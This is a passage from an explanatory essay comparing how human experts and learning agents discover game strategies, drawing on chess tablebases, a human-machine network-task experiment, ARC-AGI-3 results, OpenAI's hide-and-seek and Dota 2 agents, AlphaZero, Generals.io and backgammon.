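People can learn shorter wins. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a rook that Belle defended perfectly from a table. The win needed at most 31 moves, but after 45 Browne saw that he would not win within fifty. He studied the ending, played again later that month from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Everyone already knew that the queen wins, so Browne's difficulty was with technique. People have since learned to beat the Kling and Horwitz fortress too. In a tournament game between Manotas and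 van Riemsdijk, the player with the bishops broke it and won the knight.

Researchers have also used the tables to grade ordinary play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) takes a large database of recorded games, keeps the positions with few enough pieces for the tables to cover, and counts a move as an error only if it worsens the result, for example from a win to a draw. Amateurs make many such errors, and even the best players make some. Chess textbooks devote much of their space to these positions, and the most common ones occur thousands of times in the data. Many of the errors must therefore be failures to remember or calculate something already known, so the error rate is a poor measure of how much players have yet to discover. It also excludes moves that only delay a win, such as one that turns a 5-move win into a 50-move win.

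### Whole games: checkers, Othello and Connect Four

When researchers solved checkers and Othello, the results were what strong players had expected. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) proves that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work, described 18 years of computing on dozens of machines in Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proves the same for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions.

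Neither proof had to visit every position. A program can prove that a player can always draw by finding one good answer to each of the opponent's moves and ignoring the player's other options. Takizawa's program used alpha-beta search, a standard method that stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move useless. The result is a "weak" solution, which guarantees at least a draw from the starting position, whatever the opponent does, but does not give the value of every position that could arise after mistakes by both sides. A "strong" solution also gives those values. The current version of *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) cites 2025 work by Markus Böck that strongly solved Connect Four, a win for the first player, on the standard board using consumer hardware.

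Experts were right about the starting position, but this is weak evidence that they had missed little. They could infer that one result from how often strong players draw, and still be wrong about individual positions. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a checkers position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years. Schaeffer's program Chinook refuted this judgment in less than a second.

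### Eight pieces and beyond

The tables continue to grow. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for seven pieces in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set for eight pieces, which Bourzutschky worked on with the site's developer Niklas Fiekas from 2025. The set takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions in which at least one white pawn faces a black pawn on the same file. De Man wrote in a February 2026 forum thread, *Tablebase suggestion*, that work on some nine-piece tables was under way.

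The partial eight-piece set holds about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Players' habits explain only some of this concentration. The starting position also contributes, because the pawns begin the game facing each other and many stay that way.

The new tables have also exposed at least one clear case of search bias. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a composed puzzle in which White is supposed to draw by offering the queen, because capturing it gives stalemate. Black can instead leave the queen and win with two quiet rook moves. Unlike the 517-move win, this one was easy to try, but ChessBase says that leaving a queen uncaptured was so contrary to instinct that nobody considered it.

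Complete solutions are the firmest evidence that experts overlook things, because they prove the right answer, but they are much weaker evidence about learning agents. A table-building program works backwards through every position, while a learner has to find a win before it can learn from it. A learner could therefore miss the 66-move win for the same reason people did.

The tables also make little difference to the results of strong programs. The same forum thread reports a match of 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess program Stockfish, one of which could consult the six-piece tables. That copy scored 50.18%, an advantage of about one rating point, which is too small to distinguish clearly from luck. Either Stockfish already plays these endings almost perfectly, or most of its games are decided before reaching them.

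Complete search will not settle the question for larger games either. ChessBase expects a full set of eight-piece tables to exceed 700 terabytes, and chess starts with 32 pieces. Othello, the largest of the solved games here, has far fewer possible positions than Go.

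## Controlled experiments: people and machines given the same task

Endgame tables prove that experts overlooked wins, but they don't show how a person's search differs from a learning agent's. Researchers can compare the searches by giving people and agents the same unfamiliar task and recording every attempt. Brinkmann and colleagues did this with 1,155 people and a small learning program, using a task in which the obvious way to play is good but not the best.

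### Three losses first

Each task was a network of 12 nodes and 30 one-way links. Every link had a reward from −50 to +400 points, and players had ten moves to collect as many points as they could. They saw only the links leading out of nodes they had visited, so they could not plan the whole route in advance.

The nodes belonged to four hidden levels. Players began on the lowest level, where the best links gave 200 points. Only the highest level had links worth 400 points, and reaching it required taking at least three links that each lost 50 points. The table shows the running totals on an ideal network for a player who never accepts a loss and for one who takes all three losses right away.

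| After move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Best | −50 | −100 | −150 | 250 | 650 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 1,850 | 2,250 | 2,650 |

The short-sighted player is ahead for the first six moves, and leads by 750 points when the other player reaches the top level. Someone who climbs late, after collecting 200 points on each of the first four moves, ends with 800 − 150 + 1,200 = 1,850 points, less than by never climbing. A player can therefore reach the 400-point links and still conclude that the losses weren't worth it.

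The 30 populations each had five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human. In the other half, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. First-generation players practised on six networks and then recorded their solutions to four more. Later players practised on only two, then chose one of five players from the previous generation to learn from. They knew these players' average scores, but not which of them were machines. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and then tried each network themselves. No player saw the same network in more than one phase, so memorising a route did not help.

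The machine used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each move if the player continues well. It adjusts each estimate towards the move's immediate reward plus 0.99 times the best estimate at the next node. Suppose the agent has learned that seven moves on the top level are worth about 2,700 points. Its estimate for the last −50 link then moves towards −50 + 0.99 × 2,700 = 2,623, a high value despite the immediate loss. With more training, the estimates for the second loss and then the first rise in the same way.

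This can work only if the agent reaches the top level, which its designers ensured by making it move at random much of the time. According to the published formula, more than 80% of its moves were still random at the end of training. Training took 20,000 episodes on 1,000 networks, or about five minutes. The agent found the short-sighted strategy first and the best one later.

### What people tried

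None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the human-only populations, one person in 600 did. Brinkmann and colleagues compared people's practice attempts with random play on the same networks. In 3,090 attempts, people avoided every loss 1,785 times, while random play did so 51 times. People took exactly three losses 260 times, compared with 736 for random play, and reached the top level 192 times, compared with 924.

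Loss avoidance therefore cut visits to the top level to about a fifth, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people still got there 192 times and almost none of them developed a strategy from the experience. Many may have arrived too late to benefit, as in the 1,850-point example, or may not have connected the large rewards with the earlier losses.

Players' written notes suggest that some had considered losses and dismissed them. One wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." In the first generation of the human-only populations, seven of 120 people wrote notes that the researchers' coders read as describing the loss strategy, but these were mostly vague remarks about giving up points to gain some, and the players' scores were no better. The one person who found the strategy, in the fourth generation, wrote "I tried to keep losing till I see the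 thinker green line", presumably meaning the thicker line that marked a large reward.

### Learning the strategy from a machine

In the mixed populations, 90% of the first people who could choose whom to learn from picked a machine. The machines had the best scores, and across the whole experiment 87% of people chose the highest scorer available. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using the best strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, but the other six had lost it.

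After watching others play, about 40% of later players in the mixed populations described a strategy of accepting losses, compared with 2% in the human-only populations. In the last generation, people in mixed populations scored an average of 229 points more than those in human-only ones (95% interval 72 to 407). Brinkmann and colleagues had predicted a higher score before collecting the data. The main obstacle was therefore discovering the strategy, since many people could carry it out and explain it once they had seen it.

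### How much of this comes from the design

Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies until it gave this kind of result. In some early pilots, a few people found the best strategy on their own by reasoning backwards from the large rewards. In the fifth round, most people could learn the strategy from a demonstration, but some used it without one. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted a task that almost nobody would solve alone. They then hid the unexplored links and redesigned the networks.

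Other versions were too hard to learn. In the second round, only four in ten people could reproduce the strategy even after reading a description of it. The final task falls in a fairly narrow range between these extremes. On about 9% of the generated networks, people's caution would have been right, because always taking the best immediate reward beat seeking losses. The researchers also removed these networks.

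Brinkmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of similar design in which 13% of the first generation found the best strategy. So one in 600 is not an estimate of how often people miss good strategies in general.

The machine also had far more practice than the people did. Each person played ten networks in all, so the 600 people in the human-only populations made 6,000 attempts between them, less than a third of what one machine made in training. The agent learned from batches of 16 episodes, and a first-generation player's six practice attempts would not have filled one batch. In terms of the discovery formula, the machine had both far more attempts and a larger share of unusual ones, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

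The networks were small, too. With an average of 2.5 links out of each node, there are only about 10,000 possible routes of ten moves (2.5¹⁰). A computer can list them almost instantly, which is not possible for a game like Go. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that brute force would have been enough to explore the networks, and say Q-learning's main role was to extract a rule that works on new ones.

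Brinkmann and colleagues found no significant evidence that players with six practice networks avoided losses less than players with two. Loss avoidance grew over the six attempts, as one might expect of people settling into a method that works. This is some evidence against the idea that practice alone breaks the habit. But the median participant finished the whole study in under 14 minutes, so it is a poor guide to whether a devoted player would find the strategy over months.

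### What people get from each attempt

Experiments that count attempts have mostly favoured people, at least until 2026. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play a set of 90 video games in the style of the old Atari console, though simpler. People generally finished within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes. The comparison was with Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program that starts each game knowing nothing. The measure of efficiency was

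κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

In the game Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels, for a score of 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

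Much of the gap between people and learning agents comes from how they explore. In its first thousand actions, such an agent is still pressing buttons more or less at random, while people guess what the objects are and test the guess. Tsividis and colleagues built a program, EMPA, that does something similar to what people do. It keeps track of which rules could explain what it has seen, and plans to bring together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 games. When the researchers replaced this planned exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed badly in games where the player has to fetch a key or cross a dangerous road before learning anything about how to win.

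This is the depth problem from the theory of discovery, and a good guess about the rules avoids much of it. However, the researchers helped EMPA considerably by giving it the general language in which the games' rules are written. EMPA shows how valuable the right prior knowledge is, but not how a program could acquire it.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured which prior knowledge matters most to human players. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, then redrew it to hide familiar cues without changing the route to the goal. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the aim.

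| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with empty space disguised, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
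| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that a distinct object is worth visiting helps more than knowing that a key opens a door. When all the cues were hidden, people's movements looked almost random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay.

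The researchers also tested a learning agent on a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for it. Hiding cues made no significant difference to the agent, except that it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish this smaller game with familiar pictures and 6,500 without, while the agent needed around 4 million either way. Familiar pictures therefore account for only a factor of two in people's more than thousandfold advantage. Even without those pictures, people still knew, for example, that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

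### Agents that start with knowledge

Unlike the programs in those experiments, which started from nothing, large language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and they explore new games quite differently. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight language models that write out their reasoning before they act, using games like those of Tsividis and colleagues. The models typically needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while deep reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of levels, the best model 65% and Double DQN 28%. These solve rates are only roughly comparable, because people had 60 seconds per level while the models had a limited number of steps. The models' instructions also included hints about discovering rules.

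Progress since then has been fast. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. People could solve every game, in the sense that at least two testers beat each one on their only attempt, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, the model was using fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. R&D World adds that the 96% figure covers the levels the model completed in one run, and that the model used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

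That run relied on OpenAI's own supporting software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the same model scored up to 99.9% with this software and only 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up. The test also counts only actions in the game, as The Decoder notes, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Still, people no longer always learn more from each try than machines do.

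Some of the earlier human lead may have come from people being better at reading pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games as closely as possible in short strings of text. On these text versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 29 steps per level and people took 47, although a preview version of the same model had scored only 0.37% on the original test.

In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), between 21 and 30 students played each of several unfamiliar games, and the best student results beat those of every agent overall. Taking the best of more than 20 people favors the human side, and Claude Opus 5.5 still did better in two of the games. The three best students also varied their play more than the agents did, with an average similarity between successive sequences of actions of 0.54, against 0.66 for the agents. In one game, some students tested less in later episodes or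 stopped testing altogether, possibly because they found it too much effort.

### When knowledge blocks the search

The misleading pictures in Dubey and colleagues' game give a rough measure of how much wrong knowledge slows players. People finished in 1.8 minutes with accurate pictures, 4.3 with plain blocks and 6.1 with misleading pictures, so wrong expectations slowed them more than having none.

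Players find it harder to recover from an expectation that seems correct. Dubey and colleagues made another game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the players there was anything else to find, but players of a real game are usually in the same position.

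Language models have similar trouble. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one of three common failures was mistaking a new game for one from the training data. Botos and colleagues found that some models, on a second attempt at a level, repeated the exact route that had won the first time, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. This tendency was weaker in larger models of the same family and almost absent in another.

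Prior knowledge helps most when a game works the way its players expect, as most games do because people design them for other people. It leads players quickly to the designer's intended goal, but it may well steer them away from exploits, which are unintended. To find exploits, it is probably worth running some agents that know very little about how people play, even if most of their attempts are wasted.

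## Training records: what agents find, in what order and after how much play

Researchers who train an agent from nothing can save copies of it during training, which lets them see when each strategy first appeared and how many games it took. Human players leave no comparable record. In most of the recorded training runs, though, the designers gave the agent more help than the phrase "learned from scratch" suggests.

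### Hide-and-seek, stage by stage

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment the hiders score +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Agents get no points for touching objects. They can move, grab objects, and lock them so that the other team cannot move them. The seekers must stand still for the first 40% of each episode to give the hiders time to prepare.

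| Episodes so far | Team | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the fort ("box surfing") |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes too before building |

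These counts are approximate. In a separate measurement, the same set-up needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the ramp defence. A person playing one game a minute without sleeping would need about 48 years to reach the first forts and 720 years to reach box surfing. The experiment had no human players, but most people would presumably think of blocking a doorway within a few games.

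After the ramp defence, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last stage, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the movement command applies a force to the agent's body even when the agent is off the ground, so if the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The people who built the game knew this rule but had not seen that it made box riding possible, though they had no particular reason to look.

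The number of new steps each strategy requires probably explains much of the difference in timing. The hiders needed only ten million episodes to counter the seekers' use of ramps, since they could already drag and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. Box surfing took another 270 million. It requires several steps, and a seeker gains little from the first few unless it completes the rest. Each team's progress also created new problems for the other. The seekers, for example, had no use for ramps until the hiders had built forts.

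Fewer stages appeared when the surroundings varied less. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared, even with one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, four appeared if team size still varied, and only two if each team had one agent. In most of those two-stage runs, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Baker and colleagues point out that only a very specific set of actions leads to more reward, and that random variation helps agents find it. For example, in some rooms a hider can build a fort with two boxes and a wall, and later apply what it learned in rooms where building one is harder. But these runs do not fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of difficulty, because a fort without walls presumably takes more boxes every time.

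The researchers also tried replacing the contest with a reward for novelty, which an agent earns by reaching states it has seldom visited. The agent moved the boxes around a great deal when the program counted only their positions, but much less when it also counted their rotation and speed. The fuller description makes far more states count as new, and most of them are uninteresting.

Agents can miss strategies in other variants of the game. In one, hiders could eat food while they were out of sight, and a new piece appeared somewhere in a central square each time they ate one. To get the most food, they had to build a fort around the whole square. They learned to do this after 15 billion samples of play when the square was a sixth as wide as the play area, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they never learned to do it. They ignored the food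 and built a small fort for themselves, possibly because the larger one was too hard to complete in time.

In another variant, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to stop them. The hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and boxed them in, instead of walling off the food as the researchers had expected.

### Old patterns found again

Unlike hide-and-seek under these rules, Go has a long human tradition to compare with the agents' play. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board. David Silver recalls, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, that during its 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of others that people had not known.

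AlphaGo Zero rediscovered these sequences without learning from human games, so most of what players had inherited was probably sound. The joseki it dropped are weaker evidence of human error, because a program that plays only itself can also drift between equally good moves. Still, AlphaGo Zero was clearly stronger than human players. Silver reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it won 100 games to none against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. DeepMind (2017) reports that by day 40 it had also overtaken the version that beat Ke Jie, the world number one.

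AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a different order from people. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and the other extends the group in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. People learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. A teacher can explain the pattern in a minute, and the pupil can then trace it to the edge of the board. The program probably had to learn it from games in which a single stone on the far side decided the outcome of the ladder.

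*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, compares AlphaZero's training with the history of human play. AlphaZero starts by rating all 20 possible first moves about equally, then narrows its choice. Recorded human play began with a narrow range of first moves and widened over the centuries. In terms of the discovery model, AlphaZero acquires a habit during training, whereas people have partly lost the strong habit they started with. The comparison relies on recorded human games, and early players may have tried much that no one wrote down.

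AlphaZero's judgement of positions also developed in a regular order. Early in training it depended mostly on material, meaning the number and value of the pieces. Subtler factors such as king safety became important only later. A second training run developed in a very similar way, which suggests that the game itself determines much of the order. Training the same program twice may therefore add little variety.

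In the prisoner's dilemma, a much smaller game, agents nearly made a discovery before people did. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. On the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting is the dominant strategy, meaning it scores more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, each player can reward or punish the other for earlier choices.

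Agents that learned independently of each other kept defecting. As Dharna and colleagues recount, researchers then built agents called LOLA (2018) that accounted for how their own actions would change what the opponent learned. These agents found tit-for-tat, a strategy theorists had described by 1981, which cooperates first and defects only after the opponent does. A later method, M-FOS (2022), did not explicitly model the opponent and found a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described only in 2012.

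An extortioner chooses its odds of cooperating after each possible round so that its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's. If the multiple is three, the average scores satisfy

s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1).

One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only the extortioner did, 7/26 if only the opponent did, and 0 if neither did. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points a round, and the opponent averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. The opponent does worse than under mutual cooperation, but would get only 1 point a round by always defecting.

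Such a strategy consists of four probabilities, and theorists had studied the game for about 60 years before they noticed it. Agents found it because the researchers had made the opponent's learning part of the problem, not merely because the agents played more games. Dharna and colleagues remark that M-FOS could have been the first to discover extortion if events had gone slightly differently. But somebody would still have had to recognise the strategy, and without Press and Dyson's work, the researchers might have seen only an agent with unusually good scores.

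### What 45,000 years of Dota 2 means

A common explanation for agents' success in larger games is that they play much more than people. OpenAI (2019) says that OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, experienced about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. At that rate, 45,000 years would take only 180 days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the program trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reversals.

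The figure also seems to count the length of matches, not the time each player spent in them. OpenAI (2018) gave an earlier rate of 180 years of games a day, and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) put the total for all five bots at 900 years a day. If the later figure counts the same way, OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of match time, or about 525 million 45-minute matches.

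Human players collectively play on a similar scale. According to Berner and colleagues, Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and 1,000,000 players online at once from 2013 to 2019. With ten players to a match, 500,000 people fill 50,000 matches at a time, or 50,000 match-years every year. Some of those online are waiting or watching, so the true total may be lower. Even so, humans had probably played several times as much as OpenAI Five by the time the program beat the world champions.

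Both totals far exceed one person's playing time. Someone who plays two hours a day for eight years has eight months of match time, about 1/67,000 of the agent's.

In OpenAI Five's first games of Dota 2, its heroes (the game's characters) wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training they were spreading out along the map's three lanes and gathering gold, and after several days they used basic human strategies. Later, OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safest lane in exchange for control of the enemy's, a strategy professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz told OpenAI that he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him.

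The finished program also moved heroes between areas of the map more often than people do, and it more readily used abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people tend to save for a better moment. Berner and colleagues caution that the rewards they chose probably influenced its style.

### What the designers supplied

OpenAI Five trained almost entirely without human games, but its designers gave it a good deal of human knowledge. The program makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, and it is hard to tell from a win or loss which of them mattered. The designers therefore rewarded things that players generally agree are good, such as collecting gold, killing enemies and destroying towers. A win was worth 5 points and each unit of gold 0.006, so before adjustments for time and teamwork, collecting about 830 gold earned a hero as much reward as winning.

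This guidance greatly reduced the training needed. When OpenAI rewarded a version of its earlier one-on-one program only for wins and losses, that version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well short of the best version. But some of the guidance proved unnecessary. The team had used a special reward to teach creep blocking, in which a hero slows down its own side's minor troops. Then a team member left a two-on-two version training over a vacation, and it learned creep blocking without the reward.

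The designers also wrote fixed rules for several decisions, including which items to buy and the order in which to improve a hero's abilities. OpenAI Five therefore could not have discovered a better order of purchases, however long it trained. In training, the designers varied the purchases at random, using data on what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues say this was the only part of the system that relied on human games. The program could also play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allowed 6,188 of about 168 million possible teams of five.

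New actions were risky to add because the agents sometimes learned never to use them before meeting the few situations in which they helped. A similar problem arose with Roshan, a powerful monster that either team can attack. Early in training the agents had no chance against Roshan and learned to keep away, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they no longer tried. The designers solved this by setting Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in training games, so that even weak teams sometimes beat it. Poker players had similarly ignored overbets because they had mostly seen them fail.

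The designers also randomised much else, including the heroes' speed, starting level and gold. At one stage the agents tended to keep all five heroes together in a single lane. This was a local optimum because it brought quick rewards but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test found little benefit from this, so the agents might have escaped the local optimum without it.

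After the championship match, the team trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Using about a fifth as much computing as the original, it eventually beat the original more than 98% of the time. The original had kept its network through about twenty major changes to the game and to its own inputs and design, and had levelled off at a lower strength. The team also had better settings by the time it trained the second agent, so it is hard to tell how much training through those changes had held the original back.

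The new agent, trained from scratch, had an item called Divine Rapier from the beginning, whereas the original agent first met it five months into training. Using the item started a decline in the new agent's play, which improved again only in a run without it. As with people, what an agent learns can depend on the order in which it meets things.

### Generals.io: learning from wins and losses alone

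*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a more recent agent that needed much less guidance. It plays an online war game in which two players build up armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no other reward, although its games against itself lasted about 730 turns on average. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, whereas OpenAI Five used up to 1,536 just to update its network.

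The agent then played on the public site for two months. It was first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players. It won 189 games to 67 against one, whom the community considers the best player of all time, and 32 to 18 against the other.

Training on the full-size game from the start did not work. The generals begin at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever captures one, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the distance in five stages. The agent moved up a stage once it won 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random. To set up these stages, the designers needed to know that a short path is easier to find than a long one, but they did not need to know anything about good play.

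In a smaller experiment, Straka and colleagues compared this reward with one that gave additional feedback during the game. After 24 hours of training, the agents with extra feedback led by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games against the other agents. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points. They suspect it would shrink further with more training, so extra feedback may mainly speed up learning in this game.

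The paper describes no strategy that was new to human players. The agent may have won for other reasons, since it makes a move every half-second without tiring and receives an exact record of its opponent's total army and land over the last 512 turns. It also appears to be good at working out where the hidden general is. Once the two sides have met, one part of its network picks the right 3×3 block of the map, or a neighbouring one, on 79% of turns, while random guessing would be right on 12%. Straka and colleagues have released the replays, so experienced players can look for new ideas in them. Until somebody does, the results are evidence of superhuman strength but provide little evidence about whether the agent found new strategies.

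### Concentration, memory or freedom from habit

The amount of play gives agents a large advantage over human communities in some games and none in others. For Generals.io, the published settings imply about a million turns in each round of training. Straka and colleagues compare saved copies of the agent up to round 39,000. If the final run ended there, the agent played about 56 million games.

| Game | Agent's training | Human play | Time people need to play as much |
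|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million games (AlphaZero) | 86 million games in June 2026, on Lichess alone | About 15 days |
| Dota 2 | 45,000 match-years (OpenAI Five) | 50,000 to 100,000 match-years a year | 5 to 11 months |
| Generals.io | About 56 million games | 173,776 ranked two-player games in two months | About 54 years |

An agent can therefore make far more attempts at a new or little-played game than all human players combined. It cannot do this in chess or Dota 2, so its advantage over the community in those games must come from something other than the number of attempts.

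The most likely reason agents find strategies that human players miss is that all of an agent's games train one network. Someone who has played two hours a day for eight years has played fewer than 8,000 matches. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 matches, that player has probably never seen it, although the community as a whole encounters it many times a day. OpenAI Five would have encountered it about 50,000 times.

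These agents forget, so perfect memory is not a good explanation. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat older strategies. It also did not keep its games to train on again. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

The Generals.io agent trained only against its current self. At the end, its designers used an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds instead of the latest version. After the first few thousand rounds, this average was ahead of the latest version in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suspect that it can still handle opponents that the latest version has stopped meeting. Agents can also be copied perfectly, so every copy of a network has everything the original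 learned, while the exchange of safe lanes took years to reach Blitz.

Agents benefit most from their lack of human habits early in training. AlphaZero started with no preference among first moves but soon formed one, and OpenAI Five learned by itself to avoid Roshan. Later in training, how much an agent explores depends largely on how much variety its designers add. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games but lost 42, so its training had still left weaknesses for people to find.

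## Expert games before and after the machines

Training records can show when an agent discovered a strategy, but not whether the strategy was new to people. Determining that requires experts who know what players had already tried, or records of human games. Experts in several games have described machine play that surprised them, and for Go there are records of many thousands of professional games from before and after AlphaGo. In most of the well-known cases, people already knew the surprising move was possible and had decided against it.

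### Why experts had not played that way

Backgammon is the earliest clear case. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a program called TD-Gammon on up to 1.5 million games against itself. In backgammon, each player rolls two dice to race 15 checkers around a board, and landing on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. With an opening roll of 4-1, experts usually used the 1 to "slot", which means putting a lone checker on a valuable point and hoping to add a second one next turn. The opponent can hit that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to advance one of its rearmost checkers. Tesauro reported in 1995 that slotting in such openings had almost disappeared from tournament play.

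Players knew both moves but could hardly have compared them by their results. Suppose one move gains 0.03 points a game more than the other, and the result of a single game typically varies by 1.5 points. Players would then need about 20,000 games with each move to tell the difference from luck, and only one game in 15 begins with this roll. A computer can play the position out tens of thousands of times with each move and compare the averages.

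Move 37 comes closer to a strategy that nobody had considered. Marc Lanctot watched the game in DeepMind's London office. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, he recalls that the colleague explaining the moves stopped in surprise, then spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had played it. Some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. DeepMind estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. People have played so much Go that, even at that rate, someone has probably played a similar move before, but nobody could have measured how good it was until strong programs existed.

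AlphaGo's other games suggest why players avoided some of its moves. A Go player can take secure territory or build influence, a looser hold over open areas whose value depends on what happens later. DeepMind describes exchanges in which AlphaGo strengthened its opponent's position to gain influence. Players usually avoid such exchanges because they involve "a definite price for uncertain profit". People in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment were also reluctant to accept a certain loss for a later gain.

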